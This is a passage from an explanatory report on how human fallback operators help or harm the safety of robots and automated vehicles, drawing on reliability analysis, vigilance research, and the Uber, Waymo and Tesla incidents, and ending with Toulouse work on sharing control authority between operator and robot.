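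Across eight pairs of steps, the estimates of d ranged from about 20% to 100%. Even the lowest exceeds THERP's "moderate" value of 14.3%. These results are preliminary, with at most 16 trials per pair. One of the two 100% estimates is based on one student, who failed both steps and was the only one to fail the first. All eight pairs also had at least one double failure, and including pairs with none would have lowered the average.

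### Operators who cause accidents

So far the operator can only rescue the robot or fail to. An operator can also take over a robot that is working properly and steer it into something. Suppose the operator intervenes t times an hour, and each intervention has a probability c of causing an accident that would not otherwise have happened. The accident rate is m without the operator and m × h + t × c with one. The operator therefore adds net risk when

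t × c > m × (1 − h).

The left side is the rate of accidents the operator causes, and the right side is the rate of accidents the operator prevents. A designer who neglects operator failure sets both h and c to zero, so in the estimate the operator can never do net harm, however often they intervene.

With m still at 0.001, an operator might miss one failure in five (h = 0.2), intervene once every ten hours (t = 0.1) and cause an accident in one intervention out of a hundred (c = 0.01). This operator prevents 0.0008 of the robot's 0.001 accidents an hour but causes another 0.001. The total is 0.0012, which is 20% worse than having no operator. Even an operator who never missed a failure would not reduce risk, because interventions would cause as many accidents as the robot would have had by itself. With h and t unchanged, the operator reduces risk only if fewer than one intervention in 125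 causes an accident.

Improving the robot makes this standard harder to meet. If m falls to 0.0001 and the operator behaves as before, the total is 0.00102, about ten times the robot's own rate. To make the system safer than the robot alone, the operator would now have to keep accidents below one per 1,250 interventions. As robots improve, operators have to intervene less often or more safely.

Telling operators to step in at the first doubt can also backfire. If that advice halves the failures they miss, to h = 0.1, but doubles their interventions, to t = 0.2, the total rises from 0.0012 to 0.0021. Limiting what an intervention can do is often more promising. An operator who can only order a stop will usually have a lower c than one who can steer, unless stopping is itself dangerous.

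The inequality counts all accidents equally, regardless of severity, so an operator who causes minor collisions but prevents fatal ones may look worse than they are. It also assumes that every uncorrected failure becomes an accident. If the robot can often stop safely by itself, the operator has fewer accidents to prevent, and the case for having an operator is weaker than the inequality suggests.

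### Where human error probabilities come from

To use these formulas for a real system, an analyst needs values for h and c. Each is a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task each time it must be done. Analysts estimate these probabilities using human reliability analysis.

The direct way to estimate an error probability is to divide failures by attempts, but rare errors require too many attempts, as with the driver tests under ISO 26262. Analysts therefore usually start from general figures and adjust them. *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1978) describes the figures in the coming handbook as "derived" data, which are generic error probabilities given with ranges.

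In THERP, the analyst breaks a job into steps, draws them as a tree that branches at each step into success and failure, and assigns each step a probability of failure. The analyst then adjusts for dependence between steps and combines the branches. If an operator misses an alarm with probability 0.01 and, having noticed it, presses the wrong control with probability 0.003, the overall chance of failure is 1 − (0.99 × 0.997), or about 0.013.

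Later methods take different routes to a figure:

- SPAR-H starts from a standard value, 0.001 for carrying out an action, and multiplies it for conditions such as stress or a poor display.
- ASEP reads the chance of a failed diagnosis off a curve that depends on the time available, then adds the chance of carrying out the response wrongly.
- ATHEANA and MERMOS have analysts write out the ways in which a crew could come to fail, and experts then judge how likely each one is.

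All of these rely on judgement at some point. Researchers are now collecting the errors people make in simulators in databases such as HuREX, SACADA and SHEEP. HuREX and SACADA use full control-room simulators, while SHEEP uses simpler ones. Yang and Park used SHEEP data and analysed students, because the professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator. These databases cover nuclear operators following written procedures, so applying their figures to a lone robot operator is extrapolation.

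### How well the methods predict real crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with partners from ten countries, is the largest test of these methods. Fourteen licensed crews dealt with two emergencies in a full control-room simulator in Halden, Norway: a ruptured tube in a steam generator and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, each in a basic and a complex version. Thirteen teams of analysts, who had not seen the crews' results, produced 14 analyses predicting how likely crews were to fail at 15 tasks.

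The predictions for a single task typically differed by a factor of about ten in the water-loss scenarios and up to a hundred in the tube-rupture scenarios, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest. Many analyses underestimated the chance of failure on the hardest tasks. In the complex tube-rupture scenario, where some radiation readings had also failed, seven of the 14 crews did not identify and isolate the damaged steam generator as required. No method was consistently too high or too low, so a regulator cannot pick one and treat its estimates as a safe upper limit.

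The study provides less evidence about easy tasks. When none of 14 crews fails, the 90% interval for the true error probability runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13, so almost any prediction fits. The researchers therefore gave more weight to whether an analysis ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty.

One cause of the optimism resembles the asymmetry between operator and robot. A team of human-error specialists using ASEP assumed that crews would have diagnosed the tube rupture correctly once they had entered the emergency procedures, and so set part of the human error to zero. In the simulator, crews still had to assess the situation and make decisions while following the procedures, and some made mistakes in doing so.

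The water-loss scenarios show how strongly crew failure can depend on machine failure. If the normal water supply cannot be restored, the crew has to start an emergency cooling method called "bleed and feed". In the basic version, all ten crews whose runs the researchers could analyse started it before the steam generators boiled dry. In the complex version, the level readings for two of the three steam generators were also wrong, and seven out of ten crews did not start it in time. The researchers judged the misleading readings to be a main cause. A designer who had measured h only in the basic version would have seen no failures.

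All seven of those crews went on to start the cooling before the reactor core was damaged. Most analysis teams had used THERP's dependence formulas for this second chance, and their predictions were too pessimistic. The result does not fit high dependence, because if each crew had a 50% chance of failing again, all seven would succeed less than 1% of the time. Under moderate dependence, all seven would succeed about one time in three, so the study does not rule out moderate dependence.

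The NRC attributes this to changed conditions after the first failure, which gave the crews new information. Herberger and Boring (2016) note in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that dependence can also be negative, meaning that an error makes a later success more likely. THERP has no formula for this. With a newer NRC dependence model, analysts examine how the first failure changes the context of later actions, instead of relying on features the two actions share. For a robot's operator, this would mean checking whether the robot's failure produces clear signs and leaves enough time to use them.

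In 2016 the NRC published a second study, using four crews and a training simulator at a US plant. Nine teams applied four methods, with at least two teams per method, and this time they could visit the plant and interview its trainers. Their predictions differed less than in the first study, but teams using the same method still disagreed. When their numbers matched, their reasons sometimes differed considerably. If one team attributed most of the risk to misdiagnosis and another to errors in carrying out the response, a designer would draw different lessons from their analyses even if both estimates were 0.01.

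How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the designer wants to know. Suppose h could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.2, a hundredfold range like the widest in the Halden study. With m at 0.001, operators would miss between two and 200 accidents per million hours, a difference that could decide whether the system is acceptable. But they would prevent between 800 and 998, so h hardly affects whether to have an operator at all. That decision depends much more on c. With an intervention every ten hours, the operator is well worth having if c is 0.001, but several times more dangerous than the robot if c is 0.1.

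These results lend some support to the FAA's reluctance to put a probability on crew error, but not to leaving the error out of the safety estimate. A designer who has only a wide range for h can still check whether the design is safe at the worst value in that range.

### The operator as a controller

An analyst can also look for operator failures without estimating probabilities. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, the analyst looks for unsafe interactions between parts that may all be working as designed. The analyst describes the system as controllers that act on a process and receive feedback from it. Each controller has a model of the process, and an accident can follow when that model is wrong.

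A controller may be a person or a computer. In a talk on the method, Thomas (2018) used the same diagram for both, with "beliefs" as another name for the process model. One of his examples is a car's gear selector that returns to the same position after every shift, so its position does not show which gear the car is in. The US road safety regulator found that it gave drivers poor feedback and made it easier to select the wrong gear. Thomas notes that Audi used a similar selector but added software that applies the parking brake if the driver gets out. The driver can still be wrong about the gear, but the car is less likely to roll away.

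Other researchers have added detail to the human side of the diagram. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, extended STPA to explain why an unsafe action can seem right to the person at the time, with the pilots' pitch control on Air France flight 447 as their example. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) divides a human controller's beliefs into those about the surroundings, the automation and the process. For example, an operator may know exactly where the robot is but be wrong about what its software will do.

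#### A robot that supports patients

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms for patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions a breast X-ray requires. Staff cannot hold these patients up during the X-ray because of the radiation. The radiographer operates the robot, approves its planned movements and triggers the exposure, and the patient can stop the robot by voice.

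The researchers worked with clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives to divide the procedure into stages, from starting up the system to releasing the patient. They used a technique called SHARD to look for technical and procedural faults, and used STPA only for the radiographer and the patient. At each stage they asked how either person might act when they should not, fail to act when they should, or act too early, too late or for the wrong length of time. They then looked for possible causes, such as unclear feedback or a mistaken belief about what the robot was doing, and wrote requirements to address them.

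| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Possible effect | What the design now requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographer accepts the patient's posture before it is stable | Too much trust in the automation | The robot plans its movement from the wrong posture | A minimum period of stability; a display that marks uncertain readings as provisional |
| Radiographer triggers the X-ray without checking that the patient is still | Hurry | Unnecessary radiation | A lock on the X-ray until the posture is stable, the arms are still, and both patient and radiographer have agreed |
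| Patient moves unexpectedly while the arms are positioning them | Fright | Collision or misalignment | A pause, then new checks of posture, planned path and readiness |
| Patient does not report discomfort | Fear or difficulty communicating | Distress that nobody deals with | A check on the patient before each exposure and major movement; an easy way to signal stop |

The researchers identified 35 unsafe actions and rated 19 of them as high hazards. They also found seven kinds of error that could happen at any stage, including misreading the robot's status and trusting it too much. In many of the hazards, no component was broken, but a person did something reasonable at the wrong moment, such as confirming a step slightly early.

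The researchers used the results of SHARD and STPA to tighten the existing requirements and add eight new ones. Most of these change what the machine permits or displays instead of telling people to be careful. That particularly suits patients, who would use the robot only about once every three years and would have little chance to become practised with it.

The new checks could still fail for the same reasons as the errors they are meant to catch. The X-ray lock needs the radiographer's confirmation, and a radiographer who trusts the robot too much may confirm without looking. If the lock also reads the patient's posture from the thermal sensors that guide the robot's arms, one sensor fault could cause errors by the robot, the lock and the radiographer at once. An analysis that lists the robot's faults and the people's errors separately can miss such combinations unless someone looks for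 them.

STPA also does not show how often any of this would happen. Missing a patient's distress contributes to h and approving a movement too early contributes to c, but the analysis gives no values for either, so it cannot show whether the refined design is safe enough. Stefanakos and colleagues worked from expert opinion and a model of the procedure, without observing the robot in clinical use, and they offer their requirements as a starting point for testing. They plan usability studies and simulations, which could provide the first counts of how often radiographers approve a movement too early.

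## How operators fail as the robot's backup

A fallback operator's job is to step in when the robot fails or asks for help. They can fail to step in, which raises h in the earlier formulas, or step in and cause an accident, which raises c. Psychologists have measured failures to step in since the 1940s, mostly in laboratories and simulators. Less evidence exists on harmful interventions, and much of it comes from robotaxis, the driverless taxis now operating in several US cities.

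### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed targets. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948) describes a test that imitated their job. Volunteers sat alone for two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one a second. Twelve times each half hour, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the volunteer had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in every half hour after that. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest showed no such decline.

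Drivers show the same pattern. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton had people supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and report vehicles stopped in dangerous positions at junctions. By the end, they detected about 30% fewer of these hazards than at the start and responded more slowly.

In Mackworth's test, a signal came every two and a half minutes on average. If a robot fails once per 1,000 hours, a full-time operator would have about two failures a year to notice. The laboratory figures may therefore understate how often operators miss failures, although many real failures set off an alarm, which the signals in Mackworth's test did not.

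### Trusting a machine that usually works

People also check a machine less when it has been working well, which researchers call complacency. The standard experiment is Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simplified flight task tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught 33% of the missed faults when reliability was constant and 82% when it changed. When they only had to monitor the engine, they caught most of the faults whether or not the system's reliability changed.

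The experiment suggests that operators rely on a steady machine more than its record justifies, especially when they are busy. This "complacency" need not be a character flaw, since someone with three tasks has good reason to look least often at the one that seems to be running well without them. A designer who gives the operator other work to relieve the boredom of monitoring may make the overreliance worse.

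Operators who keep their eyes on the task can still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the car approached a stationary car or a large bag in its lane and did not react. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the object, although they were looking at it and many had their hands on the wheel. They had expected the car to deal with it, so a camera tracking their eyes would not have warned of the failure.

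### Losing track of the situation

An operator who notices a failure still has to understand it before responding usefully. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) asked people to make navigation decisions for a car journey with varying help from an expert system. When the system later broke down, people who had let it make all the decisions took longer to decide than people who had been deciding by hand. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the manual group, but understood less of what those facts meant.

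Rebuilding that understanding takes time. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimated how fast each was going. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. They were giving the traffic their full attention, not looking up from another task.

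A remote operator takes over knowing less about the situation than a driver in the seat. Someone in a control room may be connected to a car for the first time that day, on a street they have never seen, and has no feel for how it has been moving.

### Fading skill

Bainbridge predicted that operators would lose the manual skills they no longer used. Evidence since then suggests that cognitive skills fade sooner than manual ones. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and progressively removed the automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were rusty but mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.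 A fallback operator mostly needs these cognitive skills.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. It includes only examinations done without the software. Experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software's introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so something else may explain part of the fall.

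### How long a takeover takes

A takeover is a transfer of control between agents, here from robot to operator. Researchers usually time it from the robot's request to the operator's first deliberate action on the controls. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest meta-analysis of these times, covering 129 studies. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet.

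Average takeover times hide the differences between people, which matter more for safety. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) timed 26 drivers as they took control in a simulator, with no emergency and no deadline. The quickest takeover took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. People respond so differently to the same request that a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many others. Some of the slow drivers no doubt took their time because they could, so these figures do not show how they would behave in an emergency.

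Drivers can start using the controls well before they are in full command of the car. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers' steering took roughly 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they resumed control. A designer who allows three seconds for a takeover gives drivers enough time to take hold of the wheel, but not enough to steady their steering.

Nearly all these studies concern a driver sitting in the car. The times do not apply to remote operators, who first have to connect and understand the situation, but can often do so while the car is stopped.

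### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle running a developmental automated driving system struck a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, died. The car belonged to Uber and had a safety driver at the wheel, whose job was to watch the road and take over if the system went wrong. In its 2019 report on the crash, the NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

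| Time | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds before impact | Driving at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 seconds before | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| Up to 1.2 seconds before | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and fails to predict her path | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds before | Recognises the danger but holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
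| 0.2 seconds before | Starts to slow the car and sounds an alert | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 seconds before | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | | Brakes |

The phone was streaming a television programme. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because of this distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

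Uber's design relied heavily on that driver. Its engineers had built in the one-second pause to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms, and they meant the driver to handle real emergencies. But the system sounded its alert only after the pause, when even the fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' data, 0.7 seconds, was more than three times the time left before the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other.

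Uber had also made the driver's failure more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Supervisors could check recordings from the camera facing the driver but seldom did. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes.

Watching television at the wheel is a worse lapse than missing a double jump on a dial, and most safety drivers presumably did not do it. But a system that works for hours makes it seem harmless, and Uber had no effective way to detect it. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Elish's crumple zone fits this outcome well, although the driver bore a real share of the blame.

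### Safety drivers who do take over

A safety driver who takes over in time can still make a mistake. At the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, described 1,493 crashes reported between July 2021 and June 2025. In each, an automated driving system had been on at some point in the previous 30 seconds. They include 303 sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. In nearly all of them the other vehicle hit the automated one, except when the safety driver had just taken over:

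| Who was driving | Sideswipes | Automated vehicle hit the other one |
|---|---|---|
| System, with no safety driver | 242 | 8 (3%) |
| System, with a safety driver watching | 30 | 1 (3%) |
| Safety driver, after deliberately switching the system off | 24 | 8 (33%) |

Drivers take over when something is already going wrong, so their crashes start from harder situations. In some of the eight cases, the system may have put the car where a collision was likely. The data also leave out the interventions that prevented a crash. The figures therefore don't show that drivers are ten times worse than the system, and NHTSA makes no safety claims from them. They do show that a driver can take over and still hit someone.

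The table also has no category for remote operators. Espeland sorted the crashes only by whether a safety driver was in the vehicle and whether the system was on. By the first half of 2025, 89% of the reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles involved no safety driver. Usually, only a remote operator can intervene in those vehicles.

### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote operators help driverless cars in two ways. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the operator controls the steering and speed. Wrong advice can also be dangerous, even though the car has its own sensors and can in principle ignore it. An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how much can depend on one word of advice.

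At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic in both directions to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

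Unlike the Uber system, the robot understood the situation well enough to stop and ask. The operator's answer removed the reason for waiting, and nothing in the car overrode it. It is not known why the operator answered "No", and the NTSB does not describe what the operator could see, how long the answer took, or how many other cars the operator was dealing with. The wording of the question may have mattered, since it asked both whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were on. An operator who could see the bus but not the lights might also have answered "No".

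Five human drivers passed the same school bus within the same short period, so the operator did no worse than they did. But those drivers may not have noticed the bus, while the operator had been asked about it directly.

The account dates from 3 March 2026 and is preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and avoided guessing at the cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported that the NTSB has since added another case to its inquiry, in which a Waymo car passed a stopped Austin school bus on 25 March.

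#### How much of the problem was the operators

Waymo cars had been passing school buses for months before the January incident, and at first the software was at fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars are designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. It updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

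In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified came after the date Waymo gave for completing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

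Operator error does not explain all the incidents, because Waymo traced the autumn ones to software. The causes of the later ones are less clear. They happened after the software fix, which could mean that the fix was inadequate, but in the January incident the operator's answer also played a part. NHTSA is still trying to determine the causes.

Even in the January case, the operator was only part of the problem. If nobody had answered, the car might have waited until the bus moved off, or it might have set off by itself, as other cars had done in the autumn. The published account doesn't establish which it would have done. To explain the failure fully, an investigator would have to record both the operator's wrong answer and the weakness in the robot.

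### Three crashes under remote driving

Tesla's remote operators can drive its robotaxis directly, and the company has reported at least three crashes that happened while an operator was driving. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces a condensed version of the account Tesla gave NHTSA of the first crash, in July 2025. NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) covers the second, and its *Report 13781-15395* (2026) covers the third. Tesla wrote all three accounts, and NHTSA has made no finding about fault.

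| | Where the car was when the operator took over | What the operator did | What the car hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, July 2025 | Stopped at the right side of the street | Turned left across the street and mounted the kerb | A metal fence, at 8 mph |
| Austin, January 2026 | Stopped in the street, after the safety monitor on board asked for help | Drove straight on | A construction barricade, at about 9 mph |
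| Houston, May 2026 | Stopped on a dead-end road | Tried to get the car out, and entered a grassy slope | A hidden tree stump, at 2 mph |

In all three cases, the operator took over a car that was stopped and stuck, then drove it into a fixed object. No collision was imminent beforehand. A car stopped in a street can be a hazard, and someone has to move it eventually, but the immediate benefit of these interventions was getting the car moving again. In the net-risk comparison, they add to the accidents that operators cause without preventing any that the robot would have caused.

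The damage was slight. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, nobody was injured in Houston, and the January record also lists no injuries. One person in the July crash had an injury that did not need hospital treatment, Electrek reported. Tesla lets its remote operators drive at up to 10 miles an hour, and a car at that speed has one sixteenth of the kinetic energy it has at 40. The limit keeps the harm from most mistakes small, though it does not make mistakes less likely.

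Every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, as Electrek also points out, because companies do not file crash reports about interventions that go well. Accident statistics likewise leave out airline crews' successful rescues.

Official data can also hide the operator's part in a crash. For the January crash, the NHTSA record lists the operator type as "None" and the automated driving system as engaged, although the written account says a remote operator had taken control. The Houston record is the first from Tesla to list the operator type as remote, according to Electrek. A count based on that field alone would therefore find only one of the three remote-driving crashes. The true total may also be higher. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, an investment newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote operators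 in NHTSA's crash reports up to November 2026.

Waymo has a much more limited tool for moving a stuck car. A specially trained operator can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo told the US Senate, in a letter quoted by Electrek, that nobody had used the tool outside training. It gives an operator fewer ways to make a mistake, but it would not have got Tesla's car out of every dead end.

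### What the companies disclose about remote operators

Waymo wrote that letter to Senator Edward Markey, who in February 2026 sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) sets out their answers and is critical of the industry throughout. But in a covering letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup.

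#### Delay

A remote operator sees the street slightly late, and the car receives the reply later still. There is no federal limit on this delay. The companies' own figures differ widely:

| Company | Typical one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | |
| Waymo, operators overseas | 250 | |
| Nuro | 200 | |
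| Motional | 300 from car to operator, 80 back | |
| Zoox | | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | None given | None given |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established an equivalent figure for remote assistance. At 10 miles an hour, a car moves about 1.3 metres in that time, far enough to hit a barricade that still looks clear of the car on the operator's screen. Tesla, the one company in the group whose operators drive at such speeds, gave no delay figures, so it is unclear whether delay contributed to its crashes.

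A quarter-second delay makes little difference to a stationary car waiting for an answer, because the operator probably takes far longer than that to read the question and look at the picture. Delay becomes serious in remote assistance when the scene changes while the operator is thinking, for instance if a bus puts out its stop arm just after the operator has judged that it is moving off. Several companies told Markey that their cars are designed to enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked at the roadside, if they cannot reach an operator in time. This does not protect against an operator who replies promptly but wrongly.

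#### Qualifications

About half of Waymo's remote assistance operators work overseas, some of them in the Philippines, the company has told the Senate. These overseas operators need a local driving licence but not an American one. At the other companies, all operators hold US licences except for a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a disability. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the operator in the Austin incident had a US licence and whether a slow connection caused the incident. That operator was in Michigan, so Waymo's licence rule for overseas operators and the longer delay of its overseas links probably don't explain what happened.

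A licence is weak evidence that someone can do this job. It shows that they once knew the rules of the road, but the drivers of the other five vehicles that passed the bus presumably had licences too. It doesn't show how well a person can judge an unfamiliar street on a screen, or whether they still judge it well late in a shift. Finding that out would require testing operators at their own desks.

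#### How often operators intervene

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their remote operators help the cars. He complains mainly that the public cannot judge how autonomous the cars are without this number. The number also matters for safety because it is the denominator of c, the chance that an intervention causes an accident.

If Tesla's operators drove cars remotely 3,000 times in the period of the three crashes, one intervention in 1,000 ended in a crash. If they did so 300,000 times, the rate was one in 100,000. The first rate would require urgent changes, while the second might be better than most drivers manage in difficult situations. Even if we knew the number of interventions, three crashes would be too few to estimate the rate precisely. For 3,000 interventions, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about one in 4,800 to one in 340.

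Without the count, an analyst can still estimate the rate at which remote driving causes crashes, t × c in the earlier notation, by dividing the three crashes by the fleet's total driving hours. But the same rate could come from frequent interventions that are nearly always safe or rare ones that often go wrong. In the first case Tesla should make its cars get stuck less often, and in the second it should change how operators drive or end remote driving. The crash rate also leaves out the accidents that operators prevent, so an analyst cannot tell from it whether operators make the fleet safer.

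Assessing remote assistance also requires knowing what share of the operators' answers are wrong. Most wrong answers cause no crash and may go unnoticed. If a company's operators answered 10,000 questions a day and got one in 1,000 wrong, its cars would act on up to ten wrong answers daily, nearly all without consequence. A company could measure its error rate by having a second person check a sample of recorded questions. Outsiders learn of such errors only by chance. Koopman points out that most of the reported school-bus incidents come from Austin because the buses there carry cameras that catch passing cars.

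## Sharing authority between two fallible agents

The Waymo car in Austin acted on its operator's wrong answer. A robot that always overruled its operator would be no safer, because its own mistakes would take effect. The Toulouse researchers looked for a way for either agent to overrule the other, depending on what is going wrong.

### Authority over a resource

Tessier and Dehais use the concept of authority, which relates two agents to a resource. Agent X has authority over resource R with respect to agent Y if X can control R to the detriment of Y. Either agent can be the person or the machine. They use authority because a designer can't tell from a measure of the robot's autonomy whether the operator may take the steering from the robot, or whether the robot may take it back.

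A resource can be a physical thing, such as the steering, a sensor or the charge in a battery. Mercier and colleagues also count information, tasks, goals and safety constraints as resources. An agent's authority over a resource grows through three rights:

- **Access:** the agent may use the resource to reach a goal, but has to wait if the other agent is using it.
- **Preemption:** the agent may take the resource whenever it needs to, even from the other agent.
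- **Control guarantee:** once the agent has the resource, the other agent cannot take it away.

One agent has a control guarantee over another exactly when the other has no right of preemption against it. If a designer guarantees the operator control of the steering, the robot can no longer take it back in an emergency. The designer can also bar an agent from using a resource even when no other agent is using it. These rights hold only between a particular pair of agents, so a robot might be allowed to take the steering from a trainee but not from an instructor.

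### Six states of authority

Mercier and colleagues represent these rights with a Petri net, a kind of diagram for systems that change in steps. Circles, called places, stand for states or conditions, and bars, called transitions, stand for events. Tokens in the places mark the current situation. A transition can fire only when all the places leading into it hold enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts tokens in the places that follow. Because a net can hold several tokens at once, it can represent two agents acting at the same time.

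The net for authority has six places, one for each combination of rights that the researchers allow. For the steering, they work out as follows:

| Robot's right | Operator's right | Who gets the steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | Preemption | Only the operator can use it |
| Access | Preemption | The operator can take it from the robot, but the robot has to wait |
| Access | Access | Whoever has it keeps it until they let go |
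| Preemption | Preemption | Each can take it from the other, again and again |
| Preemption | Access | The robot can take it from the operator, but the operator has to wait |
| Preemption | None | Only the robot can use it |

Each transition raises or lowers one agent's authority by one step.

Tessier and Dehais call mutual access a state of cooperation, and it is the only one of the six that they do not count as a potential conflict. But an operator who loses consciousness while holding the steering never releases it, and the robot waits indefinitely.

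Mutual preemption is a state of competition, which the researchers consider inefficient or even dangerous. The 737 MAX crews and MCAS competed in this way when they kept reversing each other's trim inputs.

### When the operator takes the steering

The Toulouse design includes a program on the robot, the authority controller, that checks for conflicts and can change these rights during a mission. It uses a graph of the robot's plan that records what each task needs. For example, to reach a waypoint, the robot needs energy, its position, the steering and a safe distance from obstacles. If one of these is lost, the controller can trace which parts of the plan depend on it.

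The controller recognises two kinds of conflict. In a preemption conflict, two agents are using a resource that only one can use at a time. In a destruction conflict, a resource that the plan is using has disappeared, perhaps because hardware has broken or a task has failed. Mercier and colleagues work through an example that involves both:

1. The robot is driving to a waypoint. It has access to the steering, and the operator has preemption.
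2. The operator unexpectedly moves the joystick, heading for a point that only the operator knows. The steering now has two users, so the controller detects a preemption conflict.
3. The operator has the stronger right and gets the steering. The robot can no longer carry out its plan, so the controller requests a new one that satisfies both the robot's goal and the operator's. Neither agent's rights change.
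4. The operator drives too close to an obstacle. The safe distance no longer exists, and the controller detects a destruction conflict.
5. The controller raises the robot's right to preemption, then lowers the operator's to access. The robot takes the steering and makes restoring the safe distance its goal.

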